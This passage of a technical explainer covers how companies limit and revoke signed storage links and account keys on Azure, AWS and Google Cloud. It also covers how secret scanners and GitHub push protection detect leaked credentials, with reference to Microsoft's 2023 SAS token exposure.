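This method suits a storage account whose applications still need account keys, since they can keep working with the new keys. But it is weaker, because Azure still accepts any request signed with a current key, and the applications need copies of that key. In Azure Machine Learning, a service for training models, a data connection that uses an account key stores it in a vault attached to the workspace. Microsoft's *Authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other Azure services* warns that other users of the workspace can retrieve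 the key if they have sufficient permission. A researcher who can't list the account's keys may therefore still find one in the vault and sign a link with it.

Replacing keys is also disruptive. Microsoft's *Regenerate storage account access keys* tells administrators to update the Azure Machine Learning workspace and its data connections at the same time, because updating only one of them can cause errors.

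When a company refuses account keys, users can still sign links with a user delegation key. The company can largely stop this by controlling who has permission to request that key. Microsoft requires that companies grant this permission at the level of the storage account or higher, so a researcher whose role covers only one container can't request the key unless the company also gives them the Storage Blob Delegator role, which exists for that purpose. But a researcher with a read-only data role over the whole storage account can request the key and sign links to anything they can read.

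General administrators with the Contributor role can also request the key. But that role doesn't let them read the stored files through their own login, so links they sign with the key shouldn't open any files unless they also hold a data role.

### Refusing links on AWS and Google Cloud

S3 has no equivalent of Azure's account key. Its credentials belong to users and roles and sign both ordinary requests and links, so AWS can't block the links by refusing a type of key. It can instead distinguish them by where the signature appears. Ordinary software puts the signature in a header, which is separate from the web address, whereas a link has to include it in the address.

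S3 policies can check for this difference with a condition called s3:authType. Its value is REST-HEADER for ordinary requests, REST-QUERY-STRING for signed links and POST for uploads through signed web forms. A policy that denies every value except REST-HEADER refuses both links and forms. AWS's *Amazon S3 Signature Version 4 Authentication Specific Policy Keys* gives an example of such a policy for a single bucket.

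A company can attach the rule in three places, and the coverage differs:

- A service control policy covers the organization's own users and roles, but not those in the management account.
- A resource control policy covers the organization's buckets, including requests that outsiders sign with their own credentials, but not buckets in the management account.
- A bucket policy covers one bucket and can also stop users in the management account, but anyone with permission to edit the policy can remove the rule.

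If a company's dataset sits in a bucket that a university partner can read, the partner's staff can sign links to it with their own credentials. The service control policy would not stop those links, since the signers are outside the organization, but the resource control policy would.

AWS recommends handling exceptions by having the rule ignore any user or role tagged "non-header-auth-allowed". The company then has to control who can attach the tag, or employees can exempt themselves.

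The s3:authType rule doesn't stop someone from using a leaked AWS key, because ordinary software puts the signature in the header, which the rule allows. A company therefore needs other controls for leaked keys on AWS, whereas one Azure setting disables both a leaked key and its links. S3 Tables, the part of S3 that stores data in table form, supports neither presigned URLs nor public access policies, according to AWS's *Security considerations and limitations for S3 Tables*.

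On Google Cloud, administrators can use the restrictAuthTypes constraint to refuse signed requests across a project or the whole organization. They list the types of signature to refuse, and Google rejects matching requests even when the signature is valid. Requests can be signed with either an HMAC key, which is a shared secret like an Azure account key, or an RSA private key, whose signatures are checked with the matching public key.

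| Value | What Google refuses |
|---|---|
| USER_ACCOUNT_HMAC_SIGNED_REQUESTS | Requests signed with a person's HMAC key |
| SERVICE_ACCOUNT_HMAC_SIGNED_REQUESTS | Requests signed with a program's HMAC key |
| RSA_SIGNED_REQUESTS | Requests signed with an RSA key |
| in:ALL_HMAC_SIGNED_REQUESTS | Requests signed with any HMAC key |
| in:ALL_SIGNED_REQUESTS | Requests signed with any HMAC or RSA key |

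Only the last value blocks all signed links. The fourth, which Google Cloud recommends for companies that have to meet data sovereignty requirements, still allows links signed with RSA keys. A company that chose it to meet those requirements may wrongly assume that it blocks all signed links.

Refusing HMAC keys also stops people from creating or activating keys of the refused type. Existing keys aren't deleted, but they no longer work. The constraint covers only signed requests, so a leaked RSA key would presumably still work for logging in as the program it belongs to.

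### What stops working

On AWS, employees will first notice a rule against signed links when they can't upload or download files in the S3 console, the website for managing buckets. The console's download button creates a signed link that lasts five minutes, which the rule blocks. The company can exempt those employees or have them use command-line tools, which put the signature in the request header instead of the link. Some companies may welcome this restriction, since console downloads let people copy private files to their laptops.

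Refusing signed links can also break copying between AWS regions, because S3 uses these links internally when a program copies objects from one region to another. The common commands for copying and synchronizing buckets depend on this. An AI developer's transfers of training data to regions where it has rented processors could therefore stop. The problem arises when the rule is in a bucket policy, and the developer can avoid it by exempting requests that an AWS service makes on a user's behalf. S3's replication feature does not use these links and keeps working.

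The rule can also disrupt S3 Object Lambda, which transforms files as programs read them, and Redshift Spectrum, which runs database queries on files in S3. Both can keep working with the right network configuration.

Refusing S3's signed links does not lock researchers out of SageMaker Studio, AWS's workspace for building models. Employees open Studio through what AWS calls a presigned URL, but AWS explains that this URL contains a different kind of token, unrelated to S3's signatures. The rule could affect SageMaker's hubs, however. According to AWS's *PresignedUrlAccessConfig*, SageMaker uses presigned URLs to give access to models and other content in its hubs, including models with license terms that the user must accept. A company that uses this feature should test it before applying the rule.

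Azure's setting causes more trouble for AI teams. Microsoft says that Azure Machine Learning workspaces and hubs in Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, use an account key by default to reach their storage. If an administrator refuses account keys without first changing the workspace, researchers can lose access to their data and notebooks.

Microsoft now lets companies switch these workspaces to identity-based access. Notebooks then access the storage with the researcher's own login, and training jobs use a managed identity, a login that Azure gives to a program. Researchers who need to write data must have two roles on the storage account, one for blobs and one for files. Some features need further roles. Model packages, which bundle a model with what it needs to run, still don't work in this mode. A compute instance, the machine a researcher works on, can't use the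 identity that Azure creates for it automatically, so the company has to create and assign one itself.

A company that gives up account keys in Azure Machine Learning may give every researcher the ability to sign links. Researchers need the Storage Blob Data Contributor role, and if that role covers the whole storage account, it also lets them request a user delegation key, which they can use to sign links. This is still an improvement, because the new links expire within a week, open at most one container and identify the signer.

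Most of Azure's own tools, including its command line and the file-copying program AzCopy, can use Entra ID logins for Blob Storage. Azure Files, the service for shared network drives, needs more care because Azure's website uses account keys by default to open those drives, and Azure Cloud Shell, a command line in the browser, stores its users' files on one. Microsoft suggests setting up logins for the drives, moving them to a separate storage account, or leaving account keys enabled on their current one.

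Other companies' software can depend on account keys too. OpenShift, a platform for running applications on clusters of machines, uses them to access stored software images and shared files. Red Hat's *How to disable shared access key in all Azure storage accounts* records a request to replace them. Applications moved from S3 to Google Cloud often sign their requests with HMAC keys, so they would fail if Google refused those keys.

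### A safe order for the change

Because of these failures, a company should measure its use of keys and links before refusing them. On Azure, administrators can chart the number of requests that used an account key or a SAS token over the past 30 days. The storage logs, which they have to turn on first, show the IP address and software that made each request. The measurements should cover a full work cycle, since an evaluation that runs once a quarter may not appear in a month of logs.

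Azure's figures count all three types of SAS token together, as Microsoft points out, so the total may never reach zero even after every application has stopped using account keys. According to Wiz, the separate Storage Analytics logs include the signing key, which should help to distinguish the types. Logging costs more as requests increase, so it could be expensive for storage that training jobs read constantly.

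On AWS, S3 access logs and CloudTrail can both record which requests used a signed link, if the company has turned on logging for object requests. Administrators can group these requests by signer, bucket or software to find out whom to contact. Google Cloud has a metric that counts how often applications use HMAC keys.

These measurements miss unused links. A link in an old GitHub repository, for example, leaves no log entry until someone opens it. That is a good reason to go ahead with the refusal instead of trying to track down every link, but it also means that a partner who uses a link once a year may lose access without warning.

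The next step is to move the applications found in the logs to ordinary logins, or to user delegation links where outsiders still need access. On Azure, the company can then turn on the policy in audit mode, which within a few hours lists the storage accounts that still accept account keys. It can turn off keys on each account once its applications are ready, watch for failures, and then switch the policy to deny mode. The switch can take up to 30 minutes to take effect.

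If a company starts with deny mode, its old storage accounts will keep accepting account keys, while teams that try to create new storage accounts will get errors. Turning off account keys everywhere at once is worse, because any application that still depends on them fails immediately. On AWS, a company can limit the damage by applying the rule to a few accounts first and adding exceptions before extending it to the whole organization.

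## Limiting the signed links that remain

Some signed links will remain because no other method works in those cases. A university partner may have no login to the company's cloud, and a web browser can open a link but can't sign a request by itself. AWS also points out that a link lets people download directly from S3, so the company doesn't need to relay a large dataset through its own server.

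A company can still limit how long these links work, where they work from and how much they open. A short lifetime helps because links get copied. The signature is part of the web address, which proxies and other programs often write to their logs. S3 removes the signature from its own logs, and AWS advises customers to do the same with theirs, but a company can't clean up a partner's logs. If the link has expired by the time someone reads the log, it no longer works.

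### Azure's cap on lifetime

An Azure administrator can set an expiration policy on a storage account, which applies to all three types of SAS token. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* explains that Azure compares the administrator's limit with the link's validity interval:

validity interval = expiry time − start time

If the limit is one day, a link that runs from 9:00 on Monday to 9:00 on Tuesday complies. A link that starts at the same time but runs until 10:00 on Tuesday is valid for 25 hours, so it violates the policy from the first minute.

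By default, the policy's action is Log, so Azure accepts a link that is valid for too long and records the violation if an administrator has set up logging. If the action is Block, Azure refuses the request. Either way, people who create such a link see a warning, though presumably only if they use Microsoft's tools.

The policy's action determines whether a link that exceeds the limit still works. If the storage account in Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure had had a policy set to Log, the link that ran until 2051 would have kept working, and each use would have been logged. A policy set to Block would have refused the link. In 2023 Wiz complained that SAS tokens had no upper limit on their lifetime, and Microsoft described the expiration policy as a way to detect long-lived links. The Block action now provides an upper limit, but only where an administrator has chosen it.

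A link without a start time always violates the policy, because Azure can't calculate the interval. The start time is otherwise optional, and Microsoft tells people who create user delegation links to leave it out if they want the link to work immediately. People who follow that advice could be surprised when the link fails under Block.

The Block action has two exceptions:

- It doesn't apply to a service SAS tied to a stored access policy, which is a set of terms kept on the container instead of in the link.
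- It doesn't apply to a user delegation SAS used through the HDFS endpoint, an address for programs such as Hadoop and Spark that process large datasets.

The first exception is more serious. A user delegation SAS used through the HDFS endpoint still expires within seven days, whatever the expiration policy allows. A service SAS has no such cap, and someone could tie one to a stored access policy that runs for thirty years.

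The seven-day cap also means that an expiration policy with a longer limit has no effect on user delegation links. A shorter limit restricts the links but not the user delegation key that signs them. With a one-hour limit, a researcher can still keep a key for a week and use it to sign new one-hour links as needed.

Microsoft recommends that signed links last an hour or less and that programs request new ones as needed. This works for programs that can request links, but not for a link posted in a public GitHub repository. With a one-hour limit, the link to Microsoft's image recognition models would have expired before most readers saw it, and the team would have had to publish the models another way.

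Some services also need links that last longer. For example, a limit of less than three days on SAS tokens interrupts Azure File Sync, which syncs a company's own file servers with Azure. Each storage account has one limit, so it makes sense to keep File Sync's data in a different account from the research data.

Setting the policy on an old storage account can also cause disruption. If Azure has no creation date for either of the account's keys, the administrator must replace that key first, which breaks every link signed with it. This improves security, but partners and application owners who use those links need warning.

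Azure Policy has a built-in rule that lists storage accounts without an expiration policy. The rule checks that the setting exists, so a storage account with a ten-year limit and the Log action would presumably pass. A company also has to check the limit and the action to know whether its links are really limited.

### AWS's limit on the age of a signature

S3's signed links already last at most seven days, and many expire much sooner. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* explains that a link stops working when the credentials that signed it expire, even if the link's own expiry date is later. If a researcher signs a seven-day link on a rented AWS machine using the machine's own role, the link lasts about six hours at most. If the researcher has temporarily taken on another role, the link lasts at most one hour by default. Only an individual user's permanent keys can sign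 a link that lasts the full seven days.

A company can shorten this further with a condition called s3:signatureAge. When someone uses a link, S3 calculates the age of the signature in milliseconds:

signature age = time of the request − date written in the signature

AWS's example policy denies any request whose signature is more than 900,000 milliseconds (15 minutes) old. If an engineer signs a link at 9:00 and sets it to expire at 10:00, the policy denies requests that use the link after 9:15.

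- At 9:10 the age is 600,000 milliseconds. This is under the limit, so S3 makes its usual checks and serves the file.
- At 9:20 the age is 1,200,000 milliseconds. S3 refuses the request, although the link itself is valid for another 40 minutes.

The rule can shorten a link's life but never extend it. If the engineer had set the link to expire after five minutes, it would already have failed at 9:10.

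Azure's Block action refuses an overlong link from the start, so the person who made it will probably find out when they test it. On AWS, the same link works when tested but fails for a partner who opens it later.

S3 checks a signed link's expiry when a request begins, so a download that starts just before the link expires can run to the end, even if it's a one-terabyte file of model weights that takes nearly three hours at 100 megabytes a second. But if the connection drops after the link has expired, the partner can't resume with the same link. A dataset of 10,000 files needs 10,000 links, and if a program signs them all at once, many may expire before the partner reaches them. The program should sign each link shortly before its download starts.

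AWS says a limit below 60 seconds is impractical, since small delays or clock errors would make S3 reject valid requests. It also warns that a 15-minute limit may have no effect on some applications, cause occasional failures in others and make still others unusable.

### Links with a date in the future

The person or program that signs a link also sets the date in the signature, and that date can be wrong. For example, someone could sign a link at 9:00 but date it 15:00. S3 rejects the link if anyone uses it too long before 15:00. At 15:10, however, S3 calculates the signature's age as ten minutes and accepts the link, although the signature is six hours and ten minutes old.

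Temporary credentials narrow this gap because a link works only while the credentials that signed it are valid, and their expiry doesn't depend on the date in the signature. If the signer's credentials expire at 10:00, the link dated 15:00 never works. An administrator can set the lifetime of temporary credentials anywhere from 15 minutes to 36 hours. Permanent credentials don't expire, so a link signed with them could start working months later unless someone has deactivated the key.

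This gap is fairly small for accidental exposure. Few people will put a future date in a signature by mistake, though a computer whose clock is ahead will do so on every link it signs. The better reason to avoid permanent credentials is that the credentials themselves can leak.

The rule does not block requests signed with Signature Version 2, an older method, because AWS sets their signature age to zero, which never exceeds the limit. AWS is phasing the method out, but some regions still support it, so AWS's example service control policy includes a second statement denying requests that use it.

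### Where to attach the AWS rule

A company can put the 15-minute rule in a service control policy, a resource control policy or a bucket policy. Each gives the rule the same coverage as it gives a ban on signed links. The first two leave gaps at the management account, which AWS describes in *Service control policies (SCPs)* and *Resource control policies (RCPs)*.

The table shows which policies would limit a link, depending on who signed it and where the bucket is. A member account is any account in the organization other than the management account.

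| Signer | Bucket | Service control policy | Resource control policy | Bucket policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User in a member account | In a member account | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| User in the management account | In a member account | – | Limits | Limits |
| User in a member account | In the management account | Limits | – | Limits |
| User in the management account | In the management account | – | – | Limits |
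| Outside partner | In a member account | – | Limits | Limits |
| User in a member account | Owned by an outside partner | Limits | – | Only if the partner adds the rule |

For a company worried about its own data, the resource control policy is the best starting point. It covers every bucket in the member accounts, and the people who run those buckets can't remove it. Its main gap is that it doesn't cover the management account, where AWS advises companies not to keep data. Any bucket that has to stay there needs the rule in its own bucket policy. Unlike the other two policies, a bucket policy also covers requests by AWS's own services, although AWS knows of no service that would be expected to use signed links for such requests.

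Some applications will need links that last longer than 15 minutes. AWS suggests exempting their users or roles with a tag, as it does for the ban, but with the name "long-presigned-allowed". A company that uses these tags also has to monitor its employee login system, because that system can assign them too.

An outside partner's administrators control the tags in their own account, so they could attach "long-presigned-allowed" to one of their roles and avoid the limit. AWS's examples for resource control policies and bucket policies therefore include a second statement that applies the 15-minute limit to everyone outside the organization, with or without the tag.

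Exempting a bucket can make more sense than exempting a person, for example when one bucket holds large files for several partners. When AWS published its guide in August 2025, tags on a bucket couldn't control access to it. AWS announced in November 2025, in *Amazon S3 now supports attribute-based access control*, that they could. According to AWS's *Enabling ABAC in general purpose buckets*, the feature is off by default, so someone has to turn it on for the bucket. If they forget, the limit should stay in force, which is the safer failure. Anyone who can change a bucket's tags may be able to exempt it, so the company has to restrict that permission too.

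### Limits by network

A link that works only from certain networks is much less dangerous if it leaks, however long it lasts. On AWS, an administrator can require that requests come from a given range of internet addresses or through a particular private network. The requirement can apply to the people who sign links or to the bucket.

S3 checks where a request comes from, not where the link was signed. If a program in the company's cluster signs a link and an employee opens it at home, S3 checks the employee's home IP address. A stranger who finds the link on GitHub will therefore fail the check, even if the link was signed only a minute earlier.

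The restriction covers ordinary requests as well as signed links, so it needs exceptions for partners and for staff who work elsewhere. AWS recommends refusing signed links under those exceptions unless someone specifically needs them. If an exception allows them, a link made for one partner may work from anywhere.

Network rules on an employee apply to a signed link only if that employee signed it. When an employee requests the code of a program on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs, AWS returns a link that works for ten minutes. Lambda signs this link, so the network rules on the employee don't apply to it. The link opens only the program's code, but that code may contain a password or key.

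Azure allows a similar limit inside the link itself. The signer can add a single internet address or a range, such as 168.1.5.60 to 168.1.5.70, and Azure refuses requests from anywhere else. The field is optional, so a careless signer can leave it out. It also accepts only the older IPv4 addresses.

A link restricted to a public IP address fails for training jobs that run in the same Azure region as their data, because requests within a region always travel over private addresses. For these jobs, Microsoft recommends controlling access with a virtual network, a private network inside Azure.

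### Limits by scope

Microsoft advises people to grant as little access as possible with each link, such as read-only access to a single file. Until recently this was awkward for a model or dataset made up of many files, because the signer generally had to create a link for each file or open the whole container.

Since April 2026, a user delegation SAS has been able to cover a single folder in any Azure region. *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available* (despindola, 2026) explains that Azure treats the start of a file's name as its folder. A link for "contoso/sales" opens "contoso/sales/Q1-report.csv" and "contoso/sales/Q2-report.csv" but not "contoso/invoice.pdf". A folder link with read permission would have been enough to share Microsoft's image recognition models.

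A signed link to a folder gives access to everything beneath that folder, presumably including files added after the link was signed. Teams should therefore not keep work in progress in a shared folder while its link is valid.

A Microsoft feature in preview restricts a signed link to one named user, which limits who can use the link rather than which files it opens. The user can belong to another company if an administrator first turns on a setting in the storage account. ellievail notes that the recipient must also look up two identifiers and send them to the signer. That is reasonable for a long collaboration but probably too much trouble for sending one file.

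On S3, each signed link covers one operation on one file, but the holder can repeat that operation until the link expires. This matters most for uploads, because S3 replaces an existing file when someone uploads a new one with the same name. A leaked upload link for a model's weights would therefore let a stranger substitute a different model. A company can prevent this by having partners upload to a bucket that its programs don't load models from.

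S3 links and Azure's user delegation links can't grant more access than their signers have, so a company can create a role just for signing links and let it read only the files meant for partners. If an engineer puts the wrong file name in a link, the link won't work.

### Revoking a leaked link

Wiz and Microsoft disagreed about how well a company can disable a leaked link. Wiz wrote that the only way to revoke an account SAS, the type of link in Microsoft's exposure, is to revoke the account key, which also disables every other link signed with that key. Wiz called account SAS tokens unsafe for sharing with outsiders and advised companies against it.

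Microsoft saw no flaw in the SAS feature. It said that a customer can revoke a SAS at any time by replacing the key that signed it, and it recommended stored access policies for more precise revocation within a container.

A stored access policy keeps a link's terms outside the link. The signer creates a named policy on the container with a start time, an expiry time and a set of permissions, then puts the policy's name in the link. Azure looks up the terms when someone uses the link. According to Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies*, a customer can shorten the expiry, reduce the permissions or delete the policy, and the change immediately affects every link that names it. The company has to give each partner its own policy if it wants to be able to cut off one without affecting another.

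Wiz is right about the leaked link. Microsoft's *Create a stored access policy with .NET* states that these policies work only with a service SAS, not with an account SAS or a user delegation SAS. Microsoft recommended the policies as a more precise way to revoke links, but they could not have revoked its own researchers' link. Replacing the key would have worked, but would also have stopped every other link and program that relied on it.

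Microsoft is right that revocation is possible and that a service SAS can avoid the side effects. It is also right that the feature had no flaw in the usual sense, since nobody bypassed a check and the link opened exactly what its settings allowed. But Wiz mainly objected to the design, which let one employee create a link with full control for thirty years without leaving a record that an administrator could find. That mistake is just as likely when the feature works as intended. Microsoft's newer links for a single folder or a named user reduce the damage from such a mistake, which suggests that Wiz's objection had merit.

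The two companies largely agree on what to use instead. Wiz also recommends a service SAS with a stored access policy, or a user delegation SAS if the recipient needs access for only a short time. Both the service SAS and the operation that creates its stored access policy need an account key, so an organization that doesn't accept account keys has to use user delegation links and renew them at least once a week.

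A company can revoke user delegation links by revoking the user delegation key or by removing the signer's role on the storage account. Revoking the key is quicker and disables every link that relies on it. Removing the role also interrupts the signer's own work. Azure caches both keys and roles, so a link may keep working for a while after either change.

AWS has no way to cancel a single signed link either. The company that issued the link has to disable the credentials that signed it or remove their permissions.

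| Link | How to stop it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Azure account SAS | Replace the account key that signed it | All other links and programs that use the key |
| Azure service SAS without a stored access policy | Replace the account key that signed it | All other links and programs that use the key |
| Azure service SAS with a stored access policy | Delete or change the policy | Other links that name the policy |
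| Azure user delegation SAS | Revoke the user delegation key | Other links that rely on the key |
| AWS link signed with temporary credentials | Revoke the role's sessions that began before a chosen time | Other work and links that depend on those sessions |
| AWS link signed with permanent credentials | Deactivate the access key | Everything that uses the key |

If a training job on AWS runs under the same role that signs links for partners, an administrator who revokes the role's sessions to stop one leaked link may also interrupt the training. The job can start a new session, but the administrator may still hesitate to revoke access during an expensive run. A separate role for signing links, set up in advance, avoids this problem.

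## Scanning for leaked storage keys and links

A company can revoke a leaked link only once it knows about the leak. Azure keeps no list of the SAS tokens that employees have signed, so the company has to scan for them in the code, files and datasets where people leave them. On some platforms, a scanner can also block an upload that contains a token before any outsider sees it.

### From a match to an alert

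Most scanners start with regular expressions, which describe text patterns. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keys for Stripe, a payment service. The pattern is "sk" or "pk", then "test" or "live", then 10 to 32 letters or digits, with underscores between the parts. It finds real keys quickly, but it also matches "sk_live_" followed by a row of ones, which is plainly a placeholder.

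The scanner then discards matches that are unlikely to be secrets. Many scanners measure how random a text looks with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the text's characters that are the character i. A row of ones scores 0, and a text that uses 16 different characters equally often scores 4. Filtering out low scores removes crude placeholders, but it can't reliably separate keys from ordinary text. In an example from Basak and colleagues, "ThisIsAReallyLongString" and a random-looking string both score about 4.1. Commit IDs, which label each saved version of a project, also look random and cause many false alarms.

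Some scanners also check for a related word near a suspected key. TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, treated certain strings as access tokens for the code-hosting service GitLab if "gitlab" appeared within 40 characters. It wrongly flagged "add-a-file-using-the-", which came from the address of a GitLab help page.

A scanner can settle most of these cases by trying the credential. With an AWS key, it can ask AWS which user the key belongs to without opening any stored data. With a SAS token, it has to send a request to the storage. A company can do this with tokens from its own code, but an outsider who does it is using someone else's access. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528*, about more overly permissive tokens at Microsoft, includes Microsoft's rules for such cases. Researchers who use a token to reach data that isn't theirs break the terms of Microsoft's bounty program, but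 they may report a suspicious token without trying it.

If the credential works, the next step is to find out what it can access. AWS's response shows whether a key belongs to the root user, who has full control of the cloud account, or to an ordinary user with narrower permissions. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* covers 64,024 leaked keys that worked when the company's scanners first found them, including 10,625 root keys. For ordinary users, the scanner has to read the attached permissions, which most keys don't allow. Truffle Security tried this with 7,590 working keys and succeeded with 1,157, of which 976 belonged to administrators. That share is probably too high for leaked keys in general, since administrators are more likely to be able to read their own permissions.

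When a pattern matches, the scanner either sends an alert or blocks the upload. Blocking needs a more reliable pattern because a mistaken block stops a developer's work, while a mistaken alert only wastes a few minutes of somebody's time.

### Reading a SAS token

SAS tokens are unusual among credentials because their terms are in plain text. A scanner can judge much of a token's danger without sending any request. Here are two invented tokens, with the signatures left out:

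`sv=2022-11-02&sr=b&sp=r&st=2026-12-01T09:00Z&se=2026-12-01T10:00Z&spr=https&sig=...`

`sv=2022-11-02&ss=b&srt=sco&sp=rwdlac&se=2051-10-06T00:00Z&spr=https&sig=...`

| Field | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| sv, the version of the storage rules | 2022-11-02 | 2022-11-02 |
| sr, or ss with srt: the scope | One file | Everything in the storage account's Blob Storage |
| sp, the permissions | Read | Read, write, delete, list, add and create |
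| st, the start | 9:00 on 1 December 2026 | None, so it works at once |
| se, the expiry | An hour later | 6 October 2051 |
| spr, the protocol | Encrypted connections only | Encrypted connections only |
| sig, the signature | Made with the account key | Made with the account key |

The first token is an ordinary sharing link. If someone posts it on GitHub, strangers can download one file for up to an hour. The second token would give them full access to the storage account for almost 25 years, including the ability to replace its files.

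A scanner has to evaluate these fields together. The first token would do little harm, even with a 2051 expiry date, if it opened only a model that the team meant to publish. If the second expired after an hour, it would be dangerous until then, but anyone who found it the next day couldn't use it. A token that grants read access to one container falls between the two, and its text doesn't show whether the container holds a public dataset or someone's backups.

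A token with an si field refers to a stored access policy, so its expiry date may be set on the container instead of in the link. A scanner that treats the missing date as "never expires" would be wrong. A token with an skoid field is a user delegation SAS, which lasts at most seven days. The field identifies the signer, so the security team knows whom to contact.

AWS links contain the date of the signature and a lifetime in seconds, in a field called X-Amz-Expires. The maximum lifetime is 604,800 seconds, or seven days, so a scanner can dismiss any link signed more than seven days ago. Google's current signed URLs have the same limit and similar fields, whose names begin with "X-Goog". An old AWS link in a repository has therefore almost always expired, unlike an old Azure link, which may remain valid for decades. An AWS link also names a single file, though it doesn't generally show whether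 the link is for downloading or uploading.

Azure account keys contain no readable terms, only 64 random bytes written as 88 characters that end in "==". Many JavaScript projects list a checksum for each package they use, and these checksums have the same length and ending. A scanner that flagged every such string would hide the real keys among thousands of checksums.

Microsoft now solves this by putting a marker, the characters "+ASt", at a fixed place near the end of each new storage account key. A random string has a 1 in 64⁴ chance, or about 1 in 17 million, of having those characters there, so a match almost certainly has a real key format. Microsoft also has a broader format with a built-in marker, the common annotated security key, and GitHub's *Secret scanning expands default pattern support* (2025) lists a detector for it. Older storage account keys have no marker and remain hard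 to recognize.

### What GitHub blocks

GitHub's push protection checks new commits for secrets when a developer uploads them. If a commit matches one of GitHub's patterns, GitHub rejects the upload, and the developer can either remove the secret or bypass the block. According to GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns*, a bypass creates an alert in the repository's security tab.

Push protection has been on by default for public repositories since 29 February 2024. Companies have to pay for it in private repositories. Blocking keys early is useful there too, because teams sometimes publish a private repository years later with its whole history.

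GitHub blocks only the newest versions of a token that it can identify with confidence, since older formats cause more false alarms. That leads to uneven treatment of storage credentials:

| Credential | Default in a public repository |
|---|---|
| Azure storage account key, recent format | Blocks |
| Azure storage account key, older format | Doesn't block |
| Google Cloud service account key | Blocks |
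| Google API key | Reports but doesn't block |
| Private keys and database connection strings | Blocks only if an administrator turns this on |

A Google Cloud service account key lets a program log in and, with the right permissions, read buckets and sign links. Google API keys are simpler codes for calling Google's services. GitHub doesn't block them because Google Maps keys, which are meant to appear in public web pages, have the same format as Gemini keys, which strangers can use at the owner's expense.

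GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* lists SAS tokens among the secrets that GitHub detects, but GitHub may not block every secret it detects. Blocking all SAS tokens would be awkward because many are harmless sharing links. The defaults also change often. GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates* (2026) reports that 39 more detectors began to block by default in March, but one for the login secrets of Azure applications blocks only if a customer turns it on. GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026) reports that Google Cloud patterns were added to the default blocks in April. A team that shares data through SAS tokens should push an expired token to a test repository to see whether GitHub refuses it.

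GitHub lists an AWS access key ID and its secret key as a single pattern because neither works alone. Its scan may therefore miss both if a developer keeps them in separate files.

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) provides the best measurement of push protection so far. The company searched a snapshot of 224 million public repositories, with data up to August 2025, and tested the credentials in July 2026. It found that push protection roughly halves the rate at which the credentials it recognizes reach public code, but 51.8% of the credentials that still worked were of kinds that GitHub doesn't block by default. These figures suggest that the default block prevents about a quarter to a third of all such leaks, though this is a rough inference.

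Truffle Security also reports that the density of leaks has never been higher, with 3.72 working credentials per million files from 2014, 9.54 from 2022 and 11.62 from the first seven months of 2025. Part of that rise may only reflect the age of the keys. Owners have had eleven years to revoke a key they leaked in 2014 and only one year for a key from 2025, so more of the recent keys will still work even if people leak them at the same rate. The total is more reliable. Almost 200,000 of the working credentials date from after the block became the default, and half of all those found had been public for more than 784 days.

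### The alert that Microsoft dismissed

Push protection was not yet available when Microsoft's AI researchers posted their link in 2020. Two other scans might have caught it, including a detector for SAS tokens that Microsoft had supplied and GitHub was already running. But the detector flagged only links to sensitive content, such as disk images and private cryptographic keys. The researchers' link was for downloading models, so it would have seemed harmless to anyone who judged it by the file it named without reading its scope.

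Microsoft also regularly rescans the complete history of every public repository that belongs to it or its affiliates. This scan found the link, but the finding was marked as a false positive. Microsoft hasn't said when that happened or whether a person or a program did it. It said only that it had fixed the root cause.

A reviewer could easily close an alert about a download link in a public project's instructions, because such links belong there. Testing the link would not have revealed the problem, since a link that exposes the team's backups works just as well as one the team meant to share. The reviewer would have had to read the link's fields, which in this case gave full control of the whole storage account until 2051.

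Microsoft later expanded the GitHub detector to cover any SAS token whose expiry or privileges may be too generous. This rule is much better because it flags links based on what they allow rather than which file they name. It probably also produces more alerts, since Wiz found that organizations often use tokens with very long lifetimes. Microsoft said its own rescan now reports all overly permissive tokens correctly, but did not say how many alerts this produces or how many its staff dismiss.

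### Why reviewers stop believing alerts

Secrets are rare compared with the text around them, so even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's repositories contain 1,000,000 strings that look random enough to check, and 200 of them are working storage credentials. The scanner flags 90% of the working credentials and only 1% of everything else. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is then

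precision = (0.0002 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0002 × 0.9 + 0.9998 × 0.01) ≈ 1.8%

That amounts to 180 real alerts and 9,998 false ones, or about 56 false alarms for every leak. At five minutes per alert, the review takes 848 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work for one person. A reviewer who has closed fifty harmless alerts in a row will expect, almost always correctly, that the next one is harmless too.

Now suppose the scanner also tests whether each credential works. The test removes 99.9% of the false alarms but wrongly rejects 5% of the working credentials, perhaps because a network rule blocks the scanner. That leaves 171 real alerts and about 10 false ones, which one person can review in two days. The scanner fails to report 29 working credentials, nine more than without the test, but the company will probably fix more leaks than it would have from a list of ten thousand alerts.

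The figure of 200 is an assumption, and real rates vary widely. GitGuardian, which sells a scanner, found at least one secret in 4.61% of 69.6 million public repositories, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026). A repository can hold thousands of random-looking strings, so the share of strings that are secrets must be far lower.

Benchmarks can make a scanner look more precise. SecretBench, a collection often used to compare scanners, has 97,479 candidate strings, of which 15,084 (15%) are real secrets. The scanner in the example would have a precision of 94% on a collection like that, with the same detection and false-alarm rates.

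More accurate alerts help only if someone acts on them. When AWS discovers that a key has leaked, it can attach a policy that restricts the key and notify the owner. Truffle Security examined 7,590 working keys in August 2026 and found this policy on 929 of them. Of those, 112 had a version that AWS stopped using in 2023, so their owners had ignored the warning for about three years. Many of the keys belong to abandoned experiments that cost almost nothing to run, which helps explain why nobody acts. GitHub likewise passes leaked tokens to the companies that issued them, but those companies don't have to revoke them.

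### How accurate scanners are

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on the 818 repositories behind SecretBench. They measured each scanner's precision and its recall, which is the share of real secrets it finds. For the recall figures here, a secret counts as found if the scanner reported it anywhere in the repository that contains it.

| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
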